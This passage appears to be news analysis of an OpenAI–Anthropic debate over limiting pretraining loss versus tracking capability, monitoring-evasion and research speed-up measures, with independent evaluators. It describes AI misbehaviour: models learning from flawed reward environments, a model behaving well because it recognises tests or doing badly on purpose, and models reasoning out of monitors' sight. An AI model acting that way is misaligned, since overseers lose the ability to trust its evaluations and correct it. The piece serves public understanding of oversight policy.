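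A company could raise a model's measured loss with a small change. If a model gave every correct token 5% less probability, its loss would rise by −ln(0.95), or about 0.051. A model with a loss of 0.70 would then appear to be at 0.75, although its most likely next word would usually stay the same. Larsen and his co-authors, like Ivanov, give the more extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

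Competent evaluators would catch either trick. Kaplan's examples are harder to judge because a company could have good reasons for making the changes he describes. According to 机器之心, they include changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, and formatting text differently from the test data. A developer could also switch to a method such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of predicting one token after another. Any of these changes might raise measured loss without making the model weaker after reinforcement learning.

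Larsen and his co-authors propose that auditors read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to see whether a better predictor is hidden inside it. They acknowledge that auditors might still be unable to say whether an unusual objective counts as cheating, but they expect most serious abuse to be noticed and think the companies could amend the standard as problems appeared.

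This objection adds more to the debate than the one about reinforcement learning, because manipulation is not among the four weaknesses Pachocki had already conceded.

Kaplan thinks a capability index would be harder to manipulate. To get a lower score, a company would have to make its product worse and lose customers, or lie about the results, which an auditor could more easily detect. This argument is good for models on sale but much weaker for a model the company uses only internally, because no customer will compare that model with its reported score. The company could run the official tests with a plain prompt and few attempts, and give its own researchers a far better harness. Someone independent would therefore also need to check how hard the company tried to get a high score.

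### Whether a limit would favour riskier training

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could make models more dangerous. A company that had reached the limit could take a smaller base model and give it much more reinforcement learning. It could also move some ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where the limit would not count it.

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores well, including behaviour its designers did not intend. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and scoring. 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of the recent incidents. More intense training would give a model more chances to learn from each flaw, and could make it focus too much on scoring well.

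Anthropic also compared four models that went through post-training at about the same time. An automated audit scored how often each model misbehaved, and lower scores were better.

| Model, from the weakest base to the strongest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan thinks a stronger base model learns the intended lesson from alignment training more easily. The scores improve at every step, by 16% overall, but this is weak evidence for his conclusion. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for recognising tests, as Kaplan acknowledges, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. The comparison also leaves out the choice that a limit would create, between a strong base model and a weaker one given enough extra reinforcement learning to match its ability. Anthropic would have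 to compare those two models to test this.

Researchers are only beginning to measure such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) says that discussion of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and it proposes a way to measure the pressures involved. The paper appeared the day before Kaplan's post and has co-authors at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

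OpenAI worries most about pretraining, because as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became somewhat harder to read, and Kaplan adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning when told to. He replies that monitoring models will improve along with the models they monitor.

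That is only a partial answer, because a better monitor may notice more in a written record and infer more from a model's actions, but it cannot read reasoning the model never wrote down. So the two chief scientists are worried about different stages of training, and there is not yet enough evidence to say which adds more risk. If Kaplan is right, the best remedy may be a second limit on reinforcement learning, which Pachocki's wording would allow.

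### Anthropic's set of measures

Faisal's headline says that Anthropic thinks OpenAI's speed limit "won't work", but Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. He wants companies to track several other things alongside it:

- **General capability after full training**, using a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index. This would count the gains from reinforcement learning and would rank o3 above GPT-4.5.
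- **Ability to evade monitoring.** Evaluators would test whether a model could act without the company's oversight systems noticing.
- **The speed-up of AI research**, including how much of the work people still take part in. A company could then see whether its models were starting to drive their own improvement.

Independent evaluators inside each company would check the results. They would have access similar to an employee's and could test unreleased models directly, which METR could not do in its October assessment of Anthropic. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has also committed to such evaluators, and Apollo Research has announced a pilot with the company.

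Anthropic had already published some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Unlike loss, these figures describe the whole process of building models, so they could reveal a dangerous change in how a company works before its effects appear in a new model.

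The biggest drawback of capability scores is their timing. A company can follow loss throughout pretraining and stop before reaching a limit, but it can get a full capability score only after reinforcement learning, when the model it was supposed to be cautious about already exists. An agreement could require tests of checkpoints along the way, but the scores would depend on how much training and elicitation the company had done by then.

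The other measures are also hard to use. METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models varied widely with the choice of analysis. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A single capability score also hides differences between subjects. On Epoch's indices, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. If programming skill does most to speed up AI research, the model with the higher overall score may be less worrying.

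Kaplan connects these measures to Amodei's proposal for a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a certain number of days before using it for research on making AI more capable, which would give evaluators time to examine it.

Anthropic's last three internal models date from August, September and November, about six weeks apart on average. With a two-week wait, its researchers would have spent about a third of their time using the previous model rather than the newest. This would slow research only a little, since the previous model was usually almost as good. The main benefit would be that nobody relied on an untested model. But a wait also stores up ability that the company can use all at once when the wait ends. Larsen and his co-authors find this problem in nearly every plan for slowing down, including OpenAI's.

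### Which levels, who checks, and what happens on a breach

Anthropic's plan is more specific than OpenAI's about who would check. Embedded evaluators could see the training code, run their own tests and notice if a company's researchers used a better harness than its testers did. Their independence would still depend on the terms of access. In October, Anthropic was able to redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published accounts of Kaplan's post contain no indication that evaluators checking a limit could publish more.

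Those accounts give no level for any of the measures: no index score at which a company would have to stop, no acceptable rate of evading monitors and no length for the waiting period. Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred capability evaluations but had not named a concrete measure. Kaplan has now named one, so the complaint applies only to the missing level.

Companies that use several measures also have to decide how to combine them. Suppose each of three measures detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe one 10% of the time, independently of the others. If any one alarm is enough to stop development, the companies will catch 99% of dangerous models but also stop for 27% of safe ones. If they stop only when all three measures raise an alarm, false alarms will almost disappear, but the companies will miss nearly half of the dangerous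 models. In practice the measures would not be independent, because a model that recognises tests could do badly on purpose in all of them.

Neither company's plan includes a penalty. Under Anthropic's, an evaluator could report that a company had broken its commitment, and customers, investors or legislators might then react. Both companies would need either a contract or the kind of law that Amodei sketched in November to make their plans enforceable.

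They may not have long to work out the details. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expects major new abilities in a range that starts at 0.70, which OpenAI would reach about two and a half months after the November model at its pace since February.

### Replies from OpenAI and other companies

As of 5 December, a day after Kaplan's post, neither Pachocki nor Altman appears to have answered it in public. In November, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had left room for agreement by saying that the company was not making a specific proposal. If so, OpenAI could adopt Anthropic's capability index as one of Pachocki's "other measurements" without giving up anything it has asked for. It would be harder to decide whether to stop at a loss limit if the capability score was still low, as it would have been with GPT-4.5.

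Outside researchers mostly welcomed the exchange of data. When OpenAI published its curve, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company for sharing "more than Anthropic did". Anthropic has now largely answered that criticism. Elvis Saravia, a co-founder of the AI education group DAIR.AI, preferred the new curves to vague reports based on benchmarks that companies can game. He warned, however, that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning.

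Two days before Kaplan wrote, Larsen and his co-authors took a position between those of the two companies. They think a limit on perplexity as OpenAI described it would be good if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but less good than other ways of slowing down. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods, which neither company has proposed.

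Google, Meta and SpaceX do not appear to have published loss curves or said which measure they would accept, though Anthropic's post prompted new calls for Google to release its figures. Meta is the least likely to agree to either plan, because Zuckerberg objects to an industrywide slowdown no matter how the companies measure it.
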